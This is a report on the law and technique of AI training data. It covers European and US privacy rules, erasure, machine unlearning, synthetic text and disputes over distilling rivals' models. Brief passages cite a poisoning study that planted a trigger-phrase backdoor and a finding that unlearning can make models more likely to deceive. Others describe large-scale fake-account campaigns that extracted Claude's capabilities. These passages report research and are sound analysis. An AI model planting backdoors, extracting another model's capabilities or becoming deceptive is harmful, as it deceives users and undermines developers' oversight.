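The ruling is final, but it came in urgent proceedings, which allow only a limited examination. It also covers only data that Meta collected from its own users, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Meta could notify those users through its apps and offer them a form, whereas a company that scrapes a village forum has no such relationship with the people who write there.

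The Irish regulator did not ban Meta's training but told the company to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked. It was tougher on X, which had started training its Grok model on Europeans' posts. The regulator went to court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop using posts collected over about three months that year. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

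France's regulator, the CNIL, has published general advice instead. In 2025 it accepted that developers may rely on legitimate interest for scraping if they set precise criteria for what they collect, respect technical refusals such as robots.txt and delete irrelevant data. It also wants them to exclude sites that hold particularly intrusive information, such as health forums. Excluding these sites could remove many first-hand accounts of illness and of caring for a dying parent, the subject our developer wanted memoirs about.

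### The Italian fine

Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not properly informed people, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called this the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

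A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), which draws on the scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads on cross-border cases, and for OpenAI that had become the Irish regulator.

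The case therefore leaves open whether the training was lawful. Italy's earlier action had a more lasting effect. The Garante restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI got it restored partly by offering EU residents a form to opt out of having their personal data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an article on AI training and legitimate interest to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's member states, which negotiate in the Council, rejected the article in their April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that includes it as Article 88bis.

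KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the text, which would change the current rules as follows:

| | Current GDPR | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI training | Possible, according to the EDPB's opinion | Stated in the GDPR itself |
| Right to object | Applies when the developer relies on legitimate interest (or a public task) | Applies to all AI processing, whatever the lawful basis |
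| Special-category data in training text | Banned unless an existing exception applies | Allowed if it is only incidental; the developer must delete what it finds |

If deletion is technically impossible, the developer must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

The Council's position is not law. The two institutions can negotiate only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, rules out compromises on data protection, while the other, the conservative Aura Salla, wants real deregulation. The two negotiators had more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

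Critics and supporters also disagree about how much the new article would change. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the campaign group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, says that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, and calls this "digital expropriation". According to KIberblick, the article keeps the balancing test because it refers to the existing provision on legitimate interest. That seems the more natural reading, though companies would cite the article as a sign that their interests should usually prevail. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection bodies considered such an amendment unnecessary because the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible legal basis.

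The exception for incidental special-category data matters more for value-shaping. It could cover a developer that picks up the Catholic woman's post while crawling the whole web, but not one that looks for posts by Catholic villagers because its training data contains little about them. Because the second developer would be collecting the data deliberately, it would need her consent or have to show that she had made her beliefs public. Even searching an existing corpus for such posts could trigger the duty to delete them. The proposal therefore makes it easier to collect religious or political minorities' writing indiscriminately than to collect it deliberately in order to represent them in their own words.

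### Whose text do the filters remove?

Developers comply by leaving out sources, masking identifiers, filtering by content and offering objection forms. These methods affect the views in a corpus very differently.

Masking personal details usually removes the least text. FineWeb, for example, replaces email addresses and IP addresses but leaves names in place, which hardly affects the opinions in the text. In 2022, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell tested three systems that mask names and found the most errors on names associated with Black people and with Asian and Pacific Islander people. When the software misses a name, the person's words stay in the corpus with the name attached, so these errors weaken the groups' privacy without removing their opinions.

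Filters that delete whole documents are riskier. The clearest evidence comes from C4, whose developers discarded every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual and offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues found in 2021 that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people.

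These figures show that crude word lists can remove some groups' speech several times more often than others'. C4's filter had nothing to do with data protection, so the figures don't measure the effect of the GDPR. A filter for special-category data might be worse, because it would have to look for signs of religion, ethnicity, sexuality or political belief. It would tend to keep text by people who never mention their religion because everyone around them shares it.

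Leaving out whole sources has more predictable effects. A corpus without health forums still contains doctors' articles about chronic illness but fewer accounts by patients. Meta left out posts by users under 18, so teenagers' views reach its models mainly through other sources or through what adults say about them.

Objections come only from people who hear about the forms and care enough to respond. People who distrust large technology companies are probably over-represented among them, but there seem to be no public figures on objectors' politics, age or religion. If only a small share of users object, the effect on a model is likely to be small even if they differ from other users. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that an objection has little practical effect once training is over, a problem that falls under the separate question of erasure.

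To measure these effects, a researcher could run a developer's filters over text by authors whose religion or politics is known and compare how much of each group's text the filters keep. But a list of those authors with their religion or politics would itself contain special-category data. A separate EU law on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, may help. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* lists the law as covering the use of such data to detect bias, and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the use must be strictly necessary.

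### Public posts in US privacy law

The United States has no general federal statute like the GDPR. About twenty states have passed broad consumer privacy laws, but these generally exclude publicly available information. California's definition of publicly available information includes information that a business reasonably believes the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public, and information from widely distributed media. The state's law also excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information on matters of public concern.

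The Catholic woman's post would therefore probably fall outside California's law if she lived there. The developer would then need no legitimate interest and could ignore her objection, at least under that statute. The remark about Pavel is less certain to be excluded. California also excludes information passed on by someone Pavel told, but only if he did not restrict it to a specific audience. Telling a neighbour over the fence about a heart condition might well imply such a restriction.

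The state laws also define sensitive data differently. California includes religious and philosophical beliefs and union membership, and Virginia includes religious beliefs, but neither lists political opinions. In both states, publicly available information loses this extra protection. An American business can often treat a belief as public if it reasonably assumes the person meant to publish it, whereas a European regulator has to ask whether she clearly meant to.

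Other US rules still apply. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the main anti-hacking statute, but LinkedIn later won on breach of contract. California has clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. Still, US privacy law keeps far less public opinion out of a corpus than the GDPR could if regulators enforced it strictly. A developer that applied each region's rules to that region's residents would train on more of Americans' public arguments than Europeans'.

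### Strict rules and representation

Meta said in 2024 that without local posts it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience". The company wanted the data, but its concern is reasonable because ordinary believers and party members seldom write books or newspaper columns. If a developer removes their posts, its model may learn about Catholicism mainly from bishops and critics, and about rural politics mainly from journalists who visit during elections.

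Supporters of strict rules can answer that people did not agree to represent their group. People can lose their jobs over a remark about a union or a religion, and in some countries they can face much worse. noyb stresses that the Council's text would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, and things they wrote decades ago. The EDPB's point about self-censorship also applies to representation, because if people believe that companies will collect whatever they write, those with the most to lose may stop writing in public, and a future corpus will lack their views however permissive the law is.

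The evidence does not show which effect is larger. The conflict is greatest when developers comply by deleting whole documents or sources. For small collections, developers can also ask for explicit consent, for example from a few thousand carers or churchgoers. A collection of that size may be enough to change a model's answers on a narrow subject. The people who agree will differ from those who refuse, so the developer would need to recruit widely and record who refused.

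## Can a person's data be erased from a trained model, and would its values change?

A person who objects before training can keep their posts out of a model. After training, the developer has to remove the stored text, its influence on the weights, or both. European law gives people a right to ask for this, but nobody yet has a cheap and reliable way to remove one person's text from a large model. Even a perfect method would rarely change the model's values, because one person's text is such a small part of the training data.

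### When does the right to erasure apply?

The right to erasure comes from Article 17 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A person can demand erasure if the developer no longer needs the data for its original purpose or used it unlawfully. They can also demand it if they withdraw consent and the developer has no other legal ground for using the data, or if they successfully object to its use. The right also applies if the law requires the developer to erase the data, or if an online service collected it from a child.

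Developers that crawl the web rely on legitimate interest, so there is usually no consent to withdraw. The Catholic woman who called the hospital closure a sin would first have to object under Article 21, for example on the ground that her new employer is hostile to her party. If her objection succeeds, the developer must stop using her post and, under Article 17, erase it. If no exception allowed the developer to hold information about her neighbour Pavel's heart condition, that processing was unlawful from the start, and he can request erasure without objecting first.

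The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for processing necessary for freedom of expression and information. The health minister probably couldn't use Article 17 to remove a critical column from the newspaper's own archive. It is less clear whether a developer that trains a commercial assistant on the column can rely on the same exception.

Erasing a person's data also doesn't necessarily remove their opinions. Austria's data protection authority accepted in 2018 that a company can comply with an erasure request by making the data anonymous, so the woman's argument about old people might stay in the corpus.

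*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, treats the dataset and the model separately. A developer can often find a post in a dataset if its author supplies the web address or username. The developer normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. Finding a person's data in the weights is much harder, and the developer may refuse to retrain the model if the cost would be disproportionate to the harm that person faces. In the CNIL's example, the developer of a large language model may in principle refuse a public figure's request to erase accurate information about their office. But if an insurance model reveals how much a claimant received, its developer must in principle find a solution. The CNIL also warns that if the technology improves, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

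### Do the weights hold personal data?

Article 17 applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that language models never contain any. It reasoned that a model splits text into tokens, such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" for the name "Mia Müller", and that the weights record only how such fragments tend to follow one another. The authority contrasted this with a vehicle identification number, which identifies a particular car and, through it, the owner. It accepted that researchers had extracted training text from models, but thought this took too much expertise and effort to count as a reasonably likely way of identifying someone.

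On this view, people can ask for erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view of AI models in 2023.

VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, a reply from a Swiss law firm, argues that the prompt is the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts people are likely to use in a given application. This is a good objection, because an ordinary question, such as who the health minister is, can elicit personal data without an attack. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion then rejected the idea that models are always anonymous.

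Hamburg's data protection authority seems to have changed its position too. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) told Facebook and Instagram users that models absorb training data irrevocably and that its influence "cannot be removed from the model". This technical claim doesn't strictly contradict the authority's earlier legal argument. But Pesch (2025), in a submission to a German consultation, cites two independent sources who said that the authority expressly gave up its 2024 view at the Cologne court hearing on Meta's training.

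That consultation, run by Germany's federal data protection authority, received 30 responses, more than half of them from business. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) reports that one sixth of respondents thought language models were always anonymous, one sixth thought they never were, and two thirds wanted to decide case by case. For erasure and similar rights, 76% favoured measures such as output filters, and only 4% considered machine unlearning usable. These are only opinions, but they suggest that few organisations expect to remove anything from the weights.

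### What counts as unlearning?

Machine unlearning aims to produce the model the developer would have had without training on the unwanted text. Training involves random choices, so the same corpus can produce many slightly different models. Definitions of unlearning therefore compare the probability of getting a given model through unlearning with the probability of getting it by training without that text.

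Let *D* be the corpus, *S* the text to remove, and *A* the training procedure. An unlearning procedure *U* takes the trained model and changes it. **Exact unlearning** requires that, for every possible set of models *T*:

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *S*) ∈ *T*] = Pr[*A*(*D* without *S*) ∈ *T*]

In words, every outcome must be just as likely after unlearning as after training from scratch without the text. **Approximate unlearning** allows a small difference, set by two numbers, ε and δ:

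Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *S*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D* without *S*) ∈ *T*] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely after unlearning than after retraining. Few methods for large language models come with a proof that they meet this bound. Researchers usually call a method approximate unlearning if the model no longer recites the text or answers questions about it, which is a much weaker test.

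Neither definition requires the model to lose an attitude. If thousands of other people also condemned the hospital closures, a model retrained without one woman's post would still learn that attitude from them. One respondent to the German consultation similarly argued that a model would still learn about Mickey Mouse from copies and references if its developer deleted every official picture.

### Ways to remove data

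Retraining from scratch without the text produces a model that was never trained on it, and the CNIL considers this the most effective remedy. It is also the most expensive, so the CNIL lets developers collect requests and retrain periodically, with filters in the meantime. The erased text may still influence a new version of a product, because developers sometimes build new versions by training the old weights further.

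A developer can plan ahead to reduce the retraining that erasure requires. In a method that Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, the developer divides the data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions. To erase a post, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. With 20 shards, one request means repeating about a twentieth of the training. But if 60 requests fall on shards at random, they will on average hit all but one, so nearly all the training must be repeated. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the text, which is a serious handicap for a general assistant. FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, is more practical for large sources. It trains separate modules on different owners' datasets and lets the developer switch a module off later. That could work for a newspaper or a forum, but a separate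 module for each user would hardly be practical.

Gradient-based removal changes the existing weights. Pretraining adjusts them to make each passage more likely, and gradient ascent adjusts them in the opposite direction for the passages the developer wants to remove. To protect the rest of the model's knowledge, the software usually trains on other text at the same time. If *L* measures how badly the model predicts a text, it looks for weights that minimise:

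*L*(text to keep) − λ × *L*(text to forget)

The number λ sets how strongly the model is made to forget. If it is too low, the text remains in the model, and if it is too high, the model may start to write nonsense.

An output filter blocks or masks personal data in a model's answers without changing the weights, so it has no effect on the values the model has learned. The CNIL prefers a general rule against producing such data over a blacklist of people who have made requests, partly because gaps in the model's answers could reveal who is on the list. Anyone who downloads published weights can run them without the filter.

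### Does the removed information come back?

Many users run models compressed by quantization, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that quantization can reverse unlearning. In their tests, unlearned models kept about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before quantization and as much as 83% after quantization to 4 bits per weight.

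The reason is that unlearning often changes the weights too little. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports a typical change of about 0.000001 per weight in a model with 8 billion parameters. The rounded values are about 0.00084 apart, 840 times that change, so most weights round to the same value as before. In the paper's tests, forgotten knowledge returned with every gradient-based method, though only by 0.06 to 0.07 on its recovery measure. *QUAIL* (2026) found recovery above 80% in some settings and proposes a method that changes the weights more.

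In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Compression to 8 bits did no harm, but compression to 4 bits restored forgotten content even in models that had passed an audit before compression. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. A regulator that tests only the uncompressed model could therefore approve an erasure that fails when the model is compressed to run on users' own computers.

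Some newer methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports results on a benchmark that checks whether a model can recite texts it should have forgotten and whether it can answer questions about them. Lower scores mean more forgetting:

| | Before compression | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting news articles | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Answering questions about the news | 19.4 | 28.8 |
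| Reciting books | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answering questions about the books | 30.9 | 25.5 |

The wording mostly stayed forgotten, but some knowledge of the news came back. A model that never saw an article may know the same facts from elsewhere, so its score on the questions need not fall to zero for unlearning to succeed. By September 2026, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) had also reported much more durable forgetting with little loss of performance, but *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still described many methods as vulnerable.

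Further training can also restore unlearned information. Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that retraining an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts restored 88% of its original accuracy on other forgotten facts that were not in the new training data. Filtering text out before pretraining is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats, and the models resisted up to 300 million tokens of later training on the subject. An objection made before training is therefore much more effective than an erasure request made afterwards.

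All these tests concern facts and wording, so they don't show whether making a model forget a columnist's articles also removes an attitude it learned from them.

### From one person to a whole community

Suppose the Catholic woman has written 10,000 tokens online, roughly the length of a long magazine article, and the corpus has 10 trillion. Her text would be one billionth of the corpus. Text from ten million people who had each written as much would make up 1%.

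Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure* notes that Spain's regulator has received more than 7,000 complaints about erasure since the GDPR took effect in 2018. These concern all kinds of companies, and only a fraction of erasure requests lead to a complaint. Even if 7,000 people had each written 10,000 tokens of our corpus and had them erased, the corpus would shrink by only 0.0007%.

Text that makes up a tiny share of the training data can still have a large effect on a model. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted 250 documents in the training data of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. One person's ordinary posts are less likely to have such an effect, because they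 contain no unique trigger and many other people usually express the same view. A few people's text can matter more when nobody else shares their view.

The corpus might contain only 5 million tokens in which villagers describe losing their hospital. If 300 of them had written 10,000 tokens each and all had their posts erased, 60% of this text would disappear, while the corpus as a whole would shrink by 0.00003%. The model might then learn about hospital closures mainly from ministries and city newspapers. Whether this would change its answers is unknown, but Waight and colleagues' experiment with 6,400 articles suggests that a few million tokens can matter on a narrow subject.

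Coordinated objections would also leave other people's writing about the community in place. HmbBfDI explains that an objection to Meta doesn't cover posts about the objector on other people's accounts. If every resident of a village objected, the model could still learn about the village from visitors, journalists and political opponents, and it might portray the residents less sympathetically as a result of their objections.

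Article 21 could make such a campaign harder because it requires each person to give grounds relating to their own situation, although Meta accepts objections without reasons. According to ztfr.eu, the Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus included an unconditional right to object to AI training. The Council's text instead refers to the existing right, which noyb says would apply anyway.

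Removing a whole platform's data would take out far more text, but experiments on removing text have had mixed results. Removing text about AI improved the behavior of Tice and colleagues' models, whereas excluding harmful text left the top values of Minder and colleagues' models unchanged. The subject of the missing text may matter more than the amount. To test the effect on social outlook, researchers could adapt the experiment proposed for publishers' opt-outs and remove one community's posts instead. Repeating it with approximate unlearning, which takes less compute than retraining, would show whether the two methods have the same effect on values.

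### Could unlearning do harm?

Gradient-based methods can change more than the developer intended. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models to stop refusing requests on one narrow subject. The models also became less well aligned on other subjects, and the effect spread more between concepts that the model represented in similar ways. Training on examples of good conduct from the affected areas largely repaired the damage, but not always completely.

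That experiment removed a behaviour rather than a person's data, so erasing a few forum posts may be harmless. But the result gives developers a reason to repeat their tests of conduct after any unlearning, including on subjects that seem unrelated. A developer that checks only whether Pavel's heart condition has been erased wouldn't notice if the model had also become more likely to deceive.

People could also misuse the right. In *Unlearn and Burn* (2024), Huang and colleagues showed that deceptive requests to forget data that was never in the training set could ruin an image classifier's accuracy. They did not test language models. A developer can guard against this by checking that the text is in its dataset and that the request comes from the right person, but identity checks can burden honest applicants. The CNIL allows a developer to demand proof of identity only if the developer has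 reasonable doubts about who is making the request.

A political group might instead file false requests in its opponents' names to remove their posts. Retraining would remove the posts whether the request was false or genuine, so better unlearning methods don't solve this problem. The group would need a great many successful requests to change a model's general outlook, but fewer to change its outlook on a subject with little text.

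### Deleting the dataset or the model

Regulators have stronger powers when a developer has broken the law. The EDPB says they can order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. They may consider whether retraining would fix the violation. But if the developer later makes the model truly anonymous, the model could lawfully keep an outlook learned from unlawfully processed posts.

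The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, to delete face recognition models built with its users' pictures. In 2022 a settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. These were specialised systems with an identifiable source of unlawful data. A general language model is trained on a mix of lawful and unlawful text from millions of sources, so deleting it would be a much harsher penalty.

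Individuals have less power to get their data deleted. California's deletion right covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so it may not help someone whose post a crawler found on another company's website. According to legallayer's *How Do You Delete a User From a Model You Already Fine-Tuned?*, no California court or regulator has ordered a company to delete data from a model.

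US copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models under this provision. The request is strongest if the weights contain memorised articles. A court could choose a milder remedy, such as damages or a filter. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy pirated files but no models.

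These orders would affect values differently:

| Order | Effect on values already learned |
|---|---|
| Destroy the infringing or unlawful files | None in the existing model; later models trained from scratch must learn without them |
| Retrain without the unlawful text | Values change only where the removed text had no close substitute |
| Delete the model | The model's values go with it, but a replacement trained on similar text will probably learn most of them again |
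| Delete the model and everything derived from it | Also reaches models built on its weights, if the court or regulator can find them |

Deleting a model punishes the developer but is a poor way to correct a particular outlook in the model. If the developer then trains the replacement only on text that carries no legal risk, the new model might even have a narrower range of views.

Even the strictest order has limited effect once a model's weights are published, because the developer can't make millions of anonymous downloaders delete their copies. Article 17 requires a controller that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about an erasure request, and the CNIL suggests contracts that oblige users to switch to the latest version.

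## Does synthetic text avoid these laws?

A developer that can't license a text, or expects demands to erase it, can train on text that a model writes instead. How far this avoids the law depends on what the model works from. It can write documents from principles the developer has drawn up, or paraphrase existing works. A developer can also question a rival company's model and train on the answers, which is a form of distillation, where a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher".

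| Synthetic text | Copyright | Data protection | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents based on the developer's own principles | Rarely a problem unless the generator repeats memorised text | Applies to passages about real people | The generator's terms, if another company runs it |
| Paraphrases of existing works | Covers the copy given to the generator, and the paraphrase too if it stays close to the original | Applies if readers can still identify the person described | The terms of both the source and the generator |
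| Outputs of a rival's model | The rival probably owns no copyright in them | Applies to passages about real people | The rival's terms usually forbid training on them |

### Writing from principles

Suppose a developer wants its assistant to admit mistakes. It writes a page explaining why, and its own model turns the page into 100,000 stories. No publisher can opt out of this corpus or charge for it. Anthropic used a similar method when it trained Claude on documents about a constitution the company had written.

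The principles needn't be original, because copyright doesn't protect ideas. An employee may read the column about the health minister, note its argument that a state owes every village a hospital, and ask a model to defend that argument in a thousand ways. If a program reads the column instead, it makes a copy, which is subject to the rules on fair use and opt-outs.

The generator learned from other people's books, perhaps without permission, but that doesn't make each of its stories an infringement. Henderson and Lemley (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a derivative work has to be substantially similar to a particular original, and few outputs are. Under European data protection law, the EDPB also expects a company that deploys another developer's model to assess whether that developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it.

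### When does a paraphrase infringe?

Developers already paraphrase text for pretraining. In 2024, Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. Models trained on the originals and the rewrites together learned about three times as fast as models trained on the originals alone.

If a developer did this to the column, the new text could lawfully repeat the facts about the closures and the charge that the minister betrayed rural voters. Keeping the columnist's anecdotes in the same order, with the same comparisons, would be riskier, even in new words. In October 2025 Judge Stein let authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, because a jury could find the summaries substantially similar to the novel. The next month another New York judge let publishers pursue a claim over news summaries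 by the AI company Cohere. Neither judge decided whether the summaries infringed.

The *Ross* case is closer to pretraining. Many of Ross's questions closely followed Westlaw's headnotes, and turning the headnotes into questions did not make the text free to use as training data.

In Europe, a valid opt-out generally bars making the copy that the paraphrasing model needs. Even without an opt-out, it is unclear how much rewriting the mining exception allows. German law permits changes that are technically necessary for mining, but turning a column into a textbook passage probably doesn't qualify.

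The paraphrases least likely to infringe copyright may also teach a model the least, because a rewrite that keeps a memoir's way of describing grief is more likely to infringe than one that keeps only its ideas.

### Does anyone own generated text?

In the United States, probably nobody owns the copyright in text that a model wrote from a prompt alone. Henderson and Lemley cite a Copyright Office example in which a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The software chooses the rhymes, words and structure, so the poem has no human author and no copyright. Someone who edits or arranges such text can claim copyright only in their own contribution. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that an author must be human.

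A synthetic corpus that a model writes from principles usually has no copyright owner who could withdraw it. Its developer can keep it secret, but once they publish it, they would struggle to use copyright to stop a competitor from training on it. If the model instead closely paraphrases an existing text, the original author keeps the rights in any protected expression that the paraphrase preserves.

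### Generated text about real people

If a model writes a textbook passage about the minister, the passage is still her personal data. Leaving out her name may not change that if the passage mentions the country, the year and the nine hospitals she closed.

Text doesn't have to be true to count as personal data, either. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would be pointless if false statements fell outside the definition. In 2025 noyb filed a complaint for a Norwegian man after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had murdered his children. The EU's Court of Justice had already held in a 2023 case about Meta that the ban on processing special-category data applies whether or not the information is correct.

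A developer that generates moral dilemmas about real politicians could therefore create new special-category data, for example by inventing a religious motive for the hospital closures. The developer could hardly argue that the minister had manifestly made this motive public. Using fictional people avoids most of the problem. This is easy in stories about honesty but harder in text about current politics, which has to mention the people in office.

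### The inputs of one synthetic corpus

Tice and colleagues built a corpus with several layers of legal inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions from blog posts, podcasts and textbooks. One source was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a system called Agent-4 has to align its successor, Agent-5. Claude turned this into a question about how a model would train its successor.

Six other models then wrote documents about the situations in the article-based questions. They were two versions of Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI, open models from Nvidia and ServiceNow, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each question, they wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI system chose well and 2,780 in which it chose badly. In total, they wrote nearly 15 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens.

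The source text was copied into Claude's prompt, which raises the question of what permitted the copying. In the United States, research is among the uses most likely to be fair, and a qualifying European research body could rely on a copyright exception that rights holders can't opt out of. The generated question about a successor takes an idea from *AI 2027* but not its characters or wording, so it probably isn't an adaptation. Podcast transcripts may also contain personal data about the hosts and guests.

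OpenAI's and Google's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. It is debatable whether a research model with 6.9 billion parameters competes with GPT-5 or Gemini, and a company can give researchers permission. The training data of the models that generated the text would matter mainly if some of the 15 million documents repeated memorised passages. None of this implies that the researchers broke a rule.

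An outsider could answer few of these questions about a commercial model. The California law AB 2013 requires developers to describe whether and how they used synthetic data and how they generated it. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that such descriptions are extremely hard to verify from the trained model alone.

### Can a company forbid training on its model's outputs?

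Most large AI companies try to restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models. According to the terms Henderson and Lemley collected, OpenAI bars users from using outputs to develop competing models, and Microsoft bars them from using data from its AI services to create or improve any other AI service. Meta's licence for Llama 2 had a similar ban, but its licence for Llama 3.1 allows such training if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

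Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of these bans. They argue mainly that federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are copyright claims in substance. One of their examples is Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, but it accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the contract claim, because Genius was really trying to control copying. A company that sues over training on text it doesn't own would be in a similar position.

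Other appeals courts are more favourable to contracts. The Seventh Circuit held in 1996 that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the people who agree to it. That reasoning helps an AI company enforce the ban against its own customer, but not against a developer who downloads outputs the customer has published, because the developer never agreed to the contract. Tice and colleagues, for instance, have shared their data publicly.

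Some courts may also refuse to enforce a term that stops customers from competing. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, merely breaking a website's rules has not counted as unauthorised access under the main US anti-hacking law, so that law offers AI companies little help. A company can still close the customer's account, which is quicker than suing.

Henderson and Lemley also find it inconsistent that AI companies claim fair use when they train on other people's text but use contracts to stop others from training on theirs. A company that sues a rival under such a contract might create a precedent that websites could use against its own crawlers. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no company that had sued to enforce its terms of use.

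Later rulings have not settled the matter. In March 2026, a federal judge in California held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims, including breach of contract, against Anthropic over scraped posts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Anthropic had argued that these were copyright claims, an argument that could also weaken its own ban on training. The judge sent the case back to state court without deciding whether Anthropic had breached a contract. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) describes another case, in which a court found that copyright law did preempt the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself. The Reddit ruling weakens Henderson and Lemley's prediction somewhat, but it concerned posts by people, who can own copyright in them, rather than text written by a model.

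### The disputes over Chinese models

In February 2026 Anthropic said about 24,000 fake accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of campaigns to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities", as quoted in Variant's *License to Distill*.

US security agencies made a broader accusation that September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well, and said the six companies had broken American companies' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale here, the use of intermediaries to get around regional blocks, and the extraction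 of restricted capabilities.

Hansen (2026) notes in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that distillation is not explicitly illegal under US law. Hansen supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would have the Secretary of State identify foreign organisations that extract model capabilities without authorisation. A government committee would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and American companies would need a licence to deal with those added. Huxiu reported in July that the House of Representatives had passed the bill, but Hansen was still calling for its passage in mid-November.

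A separate bipartisan bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

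Developers could avoid much of this by buying conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as harder to stop than direct extraction. Contract law is also weakest here, because the buyer may never have accepted the AI company's terms. The conversations may contain users' personal data, so a buyer covered by the GDPR would need its own lawful basis for training on them.

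These proposals would protect the companies that build teacher models, but not a columnist whose work helped train one.

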